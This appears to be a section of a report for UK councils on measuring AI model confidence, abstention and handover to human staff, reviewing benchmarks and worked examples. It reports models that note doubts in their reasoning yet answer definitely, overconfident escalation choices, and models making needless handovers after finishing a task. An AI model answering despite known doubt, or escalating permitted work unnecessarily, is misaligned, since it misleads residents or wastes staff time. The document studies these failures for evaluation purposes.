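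However a model is asked how confident it is, its reply is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. Results from small models support this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. Their word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

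Larger and newer models do better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). A model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

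The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, since its Brier score equals the best one to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation, is more useful to a council. It had the worst score, 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%. A test of a large model is therefore a poor guide to the smaller version that a supplier may use to save money. None of the test questions resembled council queries, most of which do not come with four options.

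### Instructing the model to abstain

Instead of using numbers, a council could tell the model to say when it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do this, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It groups the reasons for abstaining into six scenarios: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, it depends on opinion, the background lacks a key detail, or the user's intention is unclear. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. "How much is my council tax?" has the same flaw if the resident has not given a band or an address.

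The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Across 20 models, recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset of known unknowns to almost zero on a dataset of medical questions with missing details. Model size had hardly any effect on recall. The models seldom abstained when they should have answered, so missed handovers would be a much greater danger for a council than unnecessary ones.

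Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were made from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting the two models reason for longer raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally left abstention the same or worse, although a similar test on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The models often wrote doubts into their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models detect that a problem has no solution but do not say so in their replies. A handover rule might be able to use the doubts in the reasoning, although in AbstentionBench counting them also produced more false alarms.

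These results have two limits. The models tested date from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, so newer ones may abstain more reliably. Also, a language model marked the answers, and it agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample. Describing when to abstain in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) raised recall without many more false alarms, so it is worth doing, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

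### Agreement among repeated answers

If an assistant answers the same question ten times and gives four different dates, it is probably guessing. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) compared agreement across repeated answers with stated confidence and word probabilities on two models. Agreement had the lowest calibration error and Brier score, and the highest AUROC, on every dataset.

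Comparing answers word for word would treat "You can pay monthly" and "Monthly payments are fine" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers according to meaning. The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ p_k × ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a resident asks when her first instalment is due, and seven of ten answers say 1 April, two say 15 April and one says 1 May. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

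*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports that generating ten answers per question takes too much computation in many practical cases, and offers a way to estimate uncertainty with 41% fewer answers on average. The remaining six or so would still be a lot for a phone assistant unless it could generate them at the same time.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, where the model makes up something different each time. It cannot catch an error that the model repeats. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY measured how common repeated errors are, using seven question sets and four models. For 39% to 99% of the questions a model got wrong, depending on the set, its sampled answers all meant the same thing, so the entropy was zero. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51 on four of the seven sets, no better than tossing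 a coin. A score based on how much the word probabilities varied between answers reached 0.56 to 0.81 on the same four sets.

The 99% came from invented financial summaries full of similar names and nearby figures. Even when Pawar and colleagues let the methods wrongly flag 15% of correct answers instead of 5%, the methods caught few extra errors on that set. South Cambridgeshire's assistant confused council programmes with similar names, and it might well have made the same mistake ten times if asked ten times. An assistant that reads the same outdated page before each attempt is even more likely to repeat a mistake.

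Combining signals helped, but no combination was best in every comparison. A classifier that used both word probabilities and agreement was first or joint first in 11 of 26 comparisons of model and question set, and within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. It needs marked answers from the service where it will be used. The question sets were small, with at most 200 questions each, and the uncertainty around the best method's score overlapped with that of at least one other method on every set.

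### Whether the retrieved passages are enough

An assistant that answers from council pages can also check whether its search found enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in them. A page that explains how instalments work is relevant to "When is my first instalment due?" but insufficient if it gives no date. Checking this does not require knowing the right answer, so an assistant can do it while the resident waits. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 test cases.

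The check is needed because added passages can make a model less likely to abstain. Joren and colleagues asked models the same questions with and without retrieved passages.

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this fall is welcome because the passages let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers when they should have abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may raise a model's confidence, even if the text does not contain the answer.

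Handing over whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers to general-knowledge questions, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly, partly from what they had learned in training. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence in a simple statistical model that predicts errors. At about 70% coverage, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on one dataset by more than 5%, but it made no difference for a weaker model on a harder dataset. A council would probably lose fewer correct answers by handing over whenever the passages are insufficient, since a model is unlikely to have learned one district's bin calendar.

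A model's instructions also affect whether it abstains. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the passages it was given. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it abstained in all 147 runs, even on questions it could answer from memory. For a council, this is mostly the right behaviour, because a failed search then leads to an abstention, which can trigger a handover.

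The same instruction gives much less protection when a page is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models on 1,000 questions, varying the passages supplied with each question. In one version, the passages looked relevant but did not contain the answer. In another, available for 532 of the questions, Setiawan edited a correct passage to support a wrong answer, for instance by replacing one singer's name with another. With a clear instruction to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the information was missing, but 41.6% when it was misleading. Of the answers based on misleading passages, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

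A page with last year's council tax charges works in the same way as an edited passage, because it is fluent, on the subject and apparently complete. Joren and colleagues deliberately defined sufficiency to allow for passages that contain a wrong answer, so the outdated page would pass a sufficiency check too.

### A second opinion

Another approach is to run a separate check on the answer before the resident sees it. Setiawan tried two versions, both of which ran the model a second time without any passages to get an answer from memory. In the first, the assistant abstained if the answer from memory was reasonably confident and differed from the answer based on the passages. This cut the share of misleading questions that the models answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also withheld many correct answers. In the second, a separate model trained to spot contradictions compared the answer from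 memory with each passage. This kept more of the correct answers, but failed when the memory and the passage contained the same mistake.

Neither version would help much with local facts. Both fell back on the answer from the passages when the model had no confident answer from memory, which would happen with most questions about a single council. The model might also have learned last year's charge from last year's website, and its memory would then match the outdated page. For this kind of question, it would be much better to check the answer against a database of current charges.

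Phillips and colleagues used a second check that needs less computing power, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether the answer will be right. Adding it to the entropy-based signals improved most results across four small models and three sets of questions. The classifier requires access to the model's internals, which commercial suppliers rarely give, and marking the several thousand answers it needs would be a large job for one council.

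### Confidence on the phone

On a phone line, speech recognition can introduce errors before the language model receives any text. If a caller says "I can't pay it this month" and the recogniser transcribes "can't" as "can", the assistant may confidently answer the wrong question, and none of the text-based signals will detect the error. The confidence estimate therefore has to include the recogniser's own score. If there is a 90% chance that the transcript is right and a 95% chance that the assistant answers a correct transcript correctly, the chance of a right answer is about 0.90 × 0.95, or 86%, assuming that a bad transcript always leads to a bad answer. With a threshold of 90%, the assistant would answer based on the 95% figure alone, but hands the call to a human once the recogniser's score is included.

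Speech recognisers can be overconfident too. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) studied OpenAI's Whisper on recordings with added noise, and classed a token as overconfident if it was wrong but had a confidence of at least 70%. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) retrained Whisper to give each word of a transcript a confidence score. Their smallest version matched an established method on speech similar to its training data and beat that method on eight other datasets. With a score for each word, the assistant can ask the caller about a doubtful one ("Did you say you can't pay?") without transferring the call.

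### Setting the threshold on past queries

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. To turn a confidence signal into a handover rule, a council needs marked answers to the service's own past queries.

One method converts the signal into a probability. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% were right only 80% of the time, the assistant treats 90% as 80% and applies the cost rule to the corrected figure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses a small model that can pass a task to a larger one. The threshold for doing so has the same form as the cost rule with fallible staff. Shaikh proves a limit on the extra cost that depends on how badly calibrated the corrected estimate is, and concludes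 that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for passing tasks on. The proof makes a simplifying assumption about how signals behave within an answer. The first trial, on a pair of coding models, confirmed two of three predictions.

The other method aims for a target error rate instead of estimating probabilities. Phillips and colleagues sort the marked answers by the signal, choose the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping the share of wrong answers within the target, and then apply it to new questions. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based signals led to error rates far above strict targets, because too many wrong answers looked as safe as the right ones. Adding the classifier brought the actual error rate much closer to the target.

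Small samples are a further problem because they give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 2 of 100 marked answers above a confidence threshold are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Choosing the threshold that looks best on the sample also favours one that did well by chance.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods add a margin to the threshold to allow for chance. Suppose staff have marked a set of answers and found 99 wrong ones, and the council wants no more than 10% of wrong answers to reach users.

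1. Rank the 99 wrong answers by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the tenth highest.
3. Hand over every query whose confidence is at or below it.

Suppose the threshold is the tenth-highest score among 99 wrong answers. If the next wrong answer comes from the same mix of queries, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions above, between or below those 99. It gets past the threshold only if it lands in one of the top ten positions, so the chance is 10 in 100. With n wrong answers and a limit of α on that chance, the threshold is the k-th highest score, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down. A limit of 10% needs at least 9 wrong answers, and a limit of 1% needs at least 99. If one answer in ten is wrong, finding 99 wrong answers means marking about 990 answers.

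The guarantee holds even when the signal is poor, but a poor signal raises the threshold and causes more unnecessary handovers. The guarantee limits the share of wrong answers that get through, not the share of the assistant's replies that are wrong. It is also an average over all topics, so if most of the 99 errors concerned bins, nearly every wrong answer about homelessness could get through without breaking the 10% limit. A high-risk topic therefore needs its own threshold and its own marked answers.

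A threshold set on past queries is reliable only if new queries come from the same mix. When the new council tax year begins on 1 April, an answer that was right the day before, with a confidence of 97%, becomes wrong if the assistant still finds the old page, but its confidence stays at 97%. Suppose the threshold is 92%, chosen to let through about 10 in every 100 wrong answers, and 30 of the next 100 wrong answers are out-of-date charges given with 97% confidence. All 30 get through, along with about 7 of the other 70, so the total is 37 instead of the 10 the council expected. Bills also prompt new questions, such as why a discount has disappeared, that may be rare in the marked sample.

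Changing the model has a similar effect. One signal based on the similarity of repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.75 with GPT-5.4 on Pawar and colleagues' financial summaries, so a threshold set for one model would be of little use for the other. If a supplier upgrades the model without telling the council, the guarantee stops holding without anyone noticing.

The council can set a new threshold once staff have marked enough answers from the new period, but that may take weeks. Until then, a fixed rule could send all questions about charges and discounts to staff. The council tax team is busiest in April, so the council would have to plan for the extra calls.

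## Tests of the decision to hand over

A good confidence signal does not guarantee good handover decisions. The most direct way to test those decisions is to let a model choose between acting and handing over, and check its choice.

### How cautious models are by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran this kind of test on eight models, using records of past human decisions. The models had to predict whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. They used a fifth dataset, about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a side check.

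Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case with a hint, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and predicted the outcome. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The hint indicated how accurate such predictions tend to be, so the model's choice showed how cautious it was at that level of accuracy.

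DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates. The accuracy at which the line crosses 50% is the model's implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

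A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its decisions even if it were always right. If a handover costs £5 and an error costs £50, the cost rule gives a threshold of 90%, so GPT-5-nano's threshold would happen to be about right. GPT-5-mini, the larger model from the same family, would keep most of the queries it had a 60% chance of getting right, at an average cost of £20 each. A supplier that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would make the assistant far less cautious, even if the council changed no settings.

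The researchers also ran the trials without the hint, to estimate the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint gives its accuracy as 85%, it is behaving as if it were 85% accurate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition pairs. The estimate is rough because some models' escalation rates went up and down as the accuracy given in the hint rose, so one rate could match several accuracies.

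On average, GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were 80% accurate, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments. A council that checked its assistant only across all services combined could miss the same pattern in council tax and housing.

### Stating the costs

For two of the models, the test was repeated with an extra sentence stating that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. By that standard, a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be correct. The next table shows the share of decisions that met this standard, with and without the sentence and with more or less reasoning beforehand.

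| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not improve Qwen3.5-9B's decisions overall, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out. Stating the costs helped only when the model could also reason about them. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini got about one in eight decisions wrong.

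Fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples, did better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. The model then made almost every decision correctly, including those about film ratings, which were not in its training data.

Without the accuracy hint, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. At a cost ratio of 4, where the threshold is at the edge of that range, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were correct. Council queries don't come with an accuracy figure, so the training solves only the easier part of the problem, which is deciding whether to hand over when the accuracy is known.

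None of these tasks involved a citizen's query, every prediction had only two possible answers, and the models are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. The exact thresholds probably don't apply to an assistant that a council buys now. The wide variation between models is a better reason for a council to run its own test and to repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

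### Newer models and customers who ask why

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its customer-service cases are closer to council work, with written policies, lookup tools and conversations over several turns. For each case, language models played customers of different temperaments.

The customer's manner made a large difference. On the same 132 cases, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 95% of conversations with customers who doubted themselves and 72% of those with customers who asked for reasons. Deng and colleagues found that requests for reasons can prompt unnecessary handovers. In one case, the policy required the assistant to restore a customer's service and close the case, but 17 of the 20 models restored the service correctly and then transferred the customer to a manager.

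In AbstentionBench, by contrast, models seldom abstained when they should have answered. The difference suggests that a model's caution depends heavily on the task and that a council can't assume its assistant will err in one direction. Residents often ask for reasons ("Why has my bill gone up?"), so test conversations should include such questions.

The 23-point gap for Astra is one of the largest that Deng and colleagues found. The gap between the best and worst customer types in these cases averaged 9 points across all 20 models. Another language model did much of the grading, and real customers may behave differently from simulated ones.

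### Precision and recall

Suppose a council tests two assistants on the same 1,000 conversations, 150 of which need staff. Assistant A hands over 200 conversations, 120 of which need staff. Assistant B hands over 100, 75 of which need staff. Precision is the share of handovers that were needed, and recall is the share of the 150 conversations that reached staff.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
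| Needed handovers | 120 | 75 |
| Unnecessary handovers | 80 | 25 |
| Missed handovers | 30 | 75 |
| Containment | 80% | 90% |
| Correct decisions overall | 89% | 90% |
| Precision | 60% | 75% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |

B has higher containment and precision than A and makes slightly more correct decisions overall, but it fails to hand over 75 residents who needed staff, compared with 30 for A.

If a handover costs £5 and a missed one costs £50, A costs £2,500 in total (200 × £5 + 30 × £50) and B costs £4,250 (100 × £5 + 75 × £50). B saves £500 in handovers but misses 45 more residents, so it is cheaper only if a missed handover costs less than about £11.

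B might still be better at picking out the conversations that need staff, since it may hand over fewer only because its confidence threshold is lower. The council could test this by raising B's threshold until it also hands over 200. B would then do at least as well as A if 45 or more of the extra 100 conversations needed staff, compared with about eight if the extra 100 were chosen at random.

### What counts as a handover

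Precision and recall depend on what the evaluators count as a handover. The escalation test in *SCOPE* counts one when the assistant's final reply connects the user with a human agent. One version of its grading program lists what qualifies:

- a transfer to a live agent
- a support ticket for a human specialist
- a promise that a person will get in touch
- a link that the assistant describes as an immediate live chat with a person.

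Tickets and promised calls qualify as handovers, though not in the strict sense. A council should count them separately and check how many of the promised calls staff made. A phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page does not qualify.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the British bank NatWest that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments, and sorts their cases by type. A separate model identifies customers who want to end the chat or show signs of vulnerability, and directs them to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. The paper reports precision and recall above 90% in all the main handover scenarios. The definition of handover affects how to interpret these figures, because the assistant has only abstained if the customer has to dial the number and start again.

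The test was also fairly easy. Atreya and colleagues used a set of conditional trigger phrases, so they measured whether the model reacts to wording that testers had thought of. They don't say how many phrases or conversations they used. A customer may reveal distress in less obvious words, as a resident might by writing "I can't pay it this month", and the published figures are little evidence of how the model handles those cases.

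Precision also depends on what share of customers need staff. Suppose a model catches 90% of vulnerable customers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and other customers, its precision is 90%. If only 50 of 1,000 real customers are vulnerable, it catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 others, so its precision is 32%. Atreya and colleagues do not give the mix in their test, so nobody can work out the precision in live use.

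### Deciding which conversations needed staff

To calculate recall, evaluators have to decide which conversations should have gone to staff. They could reasonably count a conversation if the council's written policy requires a handover, if the assistant's answer was wrong, or if the resident asked for a person. These three standards can give different results for the same conversation.

| Conversation | Policy | Wrong answer | Resident's request |
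|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant facing eviction on Friday asks for the housing form and gets the right link | Yes | No | No |
| A parent asks for the school application deadline and gets last year's date | No | Yes | No |
| A resident gets the right bin day, then asks to speak to someone | No | No | Yes |

A council would do best to record all three separately and treat a conversation as needing staff if any one applies, though a wrong answer should count only if staff would have given a better one. Separate records also help the council choose a remedy, because the tenant's case needs a fixed rule, the parent's needs an updated page and the last resident's needs an easier route to a person.

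Under the wrong-answer standard, an assistant's recall can fall when the assistant improves. Suppose an update lets assistant A correctly answer 60 of the queries that it used to hand over. Now only 90 conversations need staff, and A hands over 60 of them. Its recall falls from 80% to 67%, although it still misses only 30. The council should therefore report the number of missed handovers alongside recall, and mark the answers again after each update. Labels based on policy can stay the same until the policy changes.

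Customer service staff can usually apply the policy and recognise a request to speak to a person, but someone from the housing benefit service should judge whether an answer about housing benefit was right. Neither should know what the assistant did next, since a labeller who sees that it kept the conversation may assume that this was fine. SCOPE's program uses separate questions to determine whether the conversation warranted a handover and whether the final reply made one, then compares the answers.

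People can disagree about how to apply even a precise policy. In an example from SCOPE, a customer asks three times for a refund on a blender that never arrived. SCOPE's three-request rule doesn't count messages that add new information, and in his second message the customer mentions that the tracking page now shows a signed delivery. Under the official label, this changed the situation and no handover was due, but one version of the program counted three requests and called for a handover. Many people would agree with the program's result, since the customer wanted the same thing throughout and still had no blender.

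### When labellers disagree

Suppose two staff members separately label the same 1,000 conversations. Each marks 150 as needing a handover, but they agree on only 100 of those.

| | Second labeller: needs staff | Second labeller: does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First labeller: needs staff** | 100 | 50 |
| **First labeller: does not** | 50 | 800 |

They agree on 900 conversations, or 90%, which sounds reassuring. But two people who each picked 150 conversations at random would agree on about 74.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

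κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the first labeller's choices were the official answers, the second labeller's recall would be 67%, lower than assistant A's 80%. When labellers disagree this much, a small difference in recall between two assistants is very weak evidence that one is better.

A third person, preferably from the service concerned, can settle the 100 disputed conversations. If many of the disputes are about the same question, such as whether late wages count as hardship, the policy needs a clearer rule. The council can also publish recall both with and without the disputed conversations.

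Dropping all cases whose labels are disputed would make the test too easy. SCOPE adds a machine-written example to its training data only if two separate readings of the policy give the same label. That is sensible for training, but in a test the same rule would remove the borderline cases that assistants are most likely to get wrong.

### Choosing the conversations

Handed-over conversations are the easiest to label because staff are already dealing with them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a financial company's assistant whose handovers are labelled this way. When a conversation reaches staff, they see the assistant's attempted reply and the help articles it found, and they mark what went wrong. This produces a steady supply of labels for little extra work, but the labels don't cover missed handovers, which never appear on the staff screen.

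To estimate how many handovers B missed, staff could read a random 180 of the 900 conversations it kept. If they find 15 that needed a handover, the estimate for all 900 is 75. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 45 and 115, and B's recall between about 40% and just over 60%. A larger sample would narrow both ranges.

The sample also needs enough cases from each service. If only 10 conversations in the sample are about homelessness and need staff, and the assistant hands over eight, its true recall for homelessness could plausibly be as low as 49% or as high as 94%. A random sample will mostly contain conversations about bins and council tax, so the council should deliberately collect extra ones from rare, high-risk services. It must then weight the results by each service's share of real traffic when calculating an overall figure.

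SCOPE's test set of 286 conversations is deliberately split almost evenly between four outcomes, with 74 needed handovers, 73 conversations that the assistant rightly kept, 69 missed handovers and 70 unnecessary ones. This split is good for checking whether a grader can recognise each outcome, but it doesn't show how often each occurs in practice.

Evaluators also have to choose whether to score single replies or whole conversations. Wu and colleagues tested their assistant on 200 conversations in which it could answer, ask a clarifying question or hand over. A conversation passed only if every turn did. In one version, 97% of turns passed but only 90.5% of conversations. A council should use the conversation figure, since one wrong reply can mislead a resident. Wu and colleagues say they have not yet fully labelled whether the assistant chose the right action, so neither figure measures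 its handovers.

### Handovers that come too late

A resident may reach staff only after six useless replies, but SCOPE's labels do not record this delay because its program checks only the final reply for a handover. An assistant that hands over at the sixth request instead of the third still counts as correct.

A late handover wastes time and also makes it harder for staff to help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment at Alibaba, found that staff were much less able to rescue a conversation once the customer's frustration had built up.

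Scoring each message separately is too strict in the other direction. If a resident needs staff at the sixth message and the assistant transfers her at the fifth, ordinary scoring records an unnecessary handover and a missed one. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, proposed partial credit instead. When a conversation has one needed handover and one actual handover, their score is

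exp(−d² / (2T²(1 + λ))) if the handover is early, and

exp(−d² / (2T²(1 − λ))) if it is late.

Here d is how many messages early or late the handover came, and T sets how much error the evaluators will tolerate. λ lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value penalises late handovers more than early ones. With T = 2 and λ = 0, a handover two messages early or late scores 0.61. With λ = 0.5, it scores 0.72 if early and 0.37 if late. A council that cares more about residents' time than about staff time would choose a positive λ.

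Missed and unnecessary handovers score 0, and a conversation that the assistant rightly kept scores 1. An assistant that never handed over would average 0.85 on the 1,000 invented conversations, so the score can't replace recall. *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021) reports the score alongside F1, which combines precision and recall.

Partial credit is also wrong for emergencies. If a resident says she is in danger, the assistant should transfer her at once, and a handover two messages later is a failure. Labellers can mark the first message at which staff were needed and count any later handover as missed. They should read the conversation one message at a time, because the point where it went wrong looks much more obvious once they know the ending.

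### Using a model to do the marking

Reading thousands of conversations is expensive, so a council may want a language model to label them. At NatWest, experts and GPT-4.1 gave yes-or-no ratings to the same conversations. Atreya and colleagues report that the two sets of ratings agreed 79% to 92% of the time on factual accuracy, compliance and similar points, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and customer frustration. Frustration is one of the signs that a resident needs a person, so an automatic grader is least reliable on some of the conversations where handover matters most.

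Models also often misapply a handover policy. On SCOPE's test set, giving every conversation the same label would score 51%. When the models simply read the policy, GPT-5.4-nano scored 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69%. When SCOPE split the policy into smaller questions and combined the answers with ordinary code, their scores rose to 82% and 95%.

Even 95% accuracy may be too low for counting rare events. Suppose a grader checks the 900 conversations that B kept, and is right 95% of the time both for those that needed staff and for those that did not. It correctly flags about 71 of the 75 missed handovers and wrongly flags about 41 of the other 825, so it reports 112 missed handovers instead of 75. Staff can remove the false alarms by reading those 112 conversations, which takes much less time than reading all 900. They would also need to read a few of the conversations that the grader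 passed, to estimate how many missed handovers it overlooked.

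## Accuracy and abstention on government questions

Government rules have many conditions and change every year, so a model that predicts hotel bookings well may still do badly on council tax. Three tests use questions about government. In CitizenQuery-UK, models answer questions about British guidance from memory. In CIVI, they can search the web for answers about three other countries. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, members of the public used a working assistant. All three tests mainly measure whether answers are right, and none tests handovers, but CitizenQuery-UK and the GOV.UK Chat pilots also give some indication of how often an assistant declines to answer.

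### CitizenQuery-UK

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built their test from 2,781 gov.uk pages. A language model used the pages to write 22,066 pairs of questions and expected answers. To make the questions sound natural, the researchers based their style on posts from forums such as Reddit and gave each one an imaginary asker with an age, education and income. Some combinations are odd, such as a published example in which the asker is an employer under 18 who can't afford to give an employee a tax refund. Three people checked the quality of the pairs, but they only read the same 100.

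Scoring a reply takes four steps:

1. A small classifier looks for abstentions. Refusals and admissions of not knowing count, as do replies that only challenge the question's premise or set out two opposing views. An answer with a disclaimer, or with advice to consult an expert, does not count.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits the reply into separate claims. It has already split the expected answer into facts in the same way.
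3. The same model compares each claim with those facts and marks it as supported or unsupported.
4. A formula called F1@K turns the marks into a score between 0 and 1.

If a reply makes C claims, of which S are supported, and the expected answer contains K facts, then

precision = S / C

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the expected answer to a question about council tax arrears contains five facts, and a reply makes eight claims, four of them supported. Precision is 50%, recall is 80%, and the score is 0.62. The score falls if the reply leaves out expected facts or adds claims that the expected answer doesn't support, even if those claims are true.

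F1@K is therefore different from the share of replies that are right. If a reply makes ten claims and nine match the ten expected facts, it scores 0.90, even if the tenth gives a wrong deadline that would make a resident who relies on it late.

Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models without web search, seven on 7,355 of the questions and the four ChatGPT models on a subset of 500. The models received the imaginary asker's details, which a council assistant would rarely have. The next table gives the models' scores when they had no sample answers to imitate. The last column shows how often each model abstained when it had three sample answers.

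| Model | Mean F1@K | Median | Standard deviation | Claims beyond the number expected | Abstained | Abstained, with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.38% | 1.52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.16% | 0.68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8.4 | 0.71% | 1.58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 6.6 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.80% | 0.82% |
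| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.0 | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 11.8 | 0.22% | 0.48% |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 7.5 | 0.60% | 0.80% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 8.5 | 0.40% | 0.00% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 1.37% | 1.52% |

The models' mean scores are close together, but each model's scores vary widely. ChatGPT 5.2 has one of the highest medians but only the sixth-highest mean, so a minority of its replies must have scored very badly. For example, if 85% of its replies scored 0.95 and the rest scored 0, the mean would be 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.34, close to the published figures. Other distributions would fit too, but in all of them the typical reply is much better than the worst replies, which are the ones a handover is meant to catch.

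In one example from the Open Data Institute, the British research body that released the test, Qwen3-32B told a small charity to follow the standard deadline for personal tax returns without asking what legal form the charity took. Legal form determines which return is due and when, so a clarifying question would have prevented the error.

Six models gave shorter replies with fewer claims when they had sample answers to imitate, and five of them scored lower because they left out facts that gov.uk supports. A phone assistant has to keep its replies short, so a council should test the short version it will use.

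### Why low abstention is hard to interpret

No model abstained on more than 1.6% of the questions, with or without samples. The true rates may be lower, because the classifier wrongly labels about one valid answer in 150 as an abstention. Majithia and colleagues regard only one of the 11 rates without samples, Kimi K2's, as clearly above that error rate.

Every question was meant to have an answer, so a perfectly informed model would never abstain, and low abstention isn't a fault in itself here. The instructions for writing the questions required definite information from the page, and the researchers adjusted those instructions to stop the expected answers from deferring unnecessarily to other authorities.

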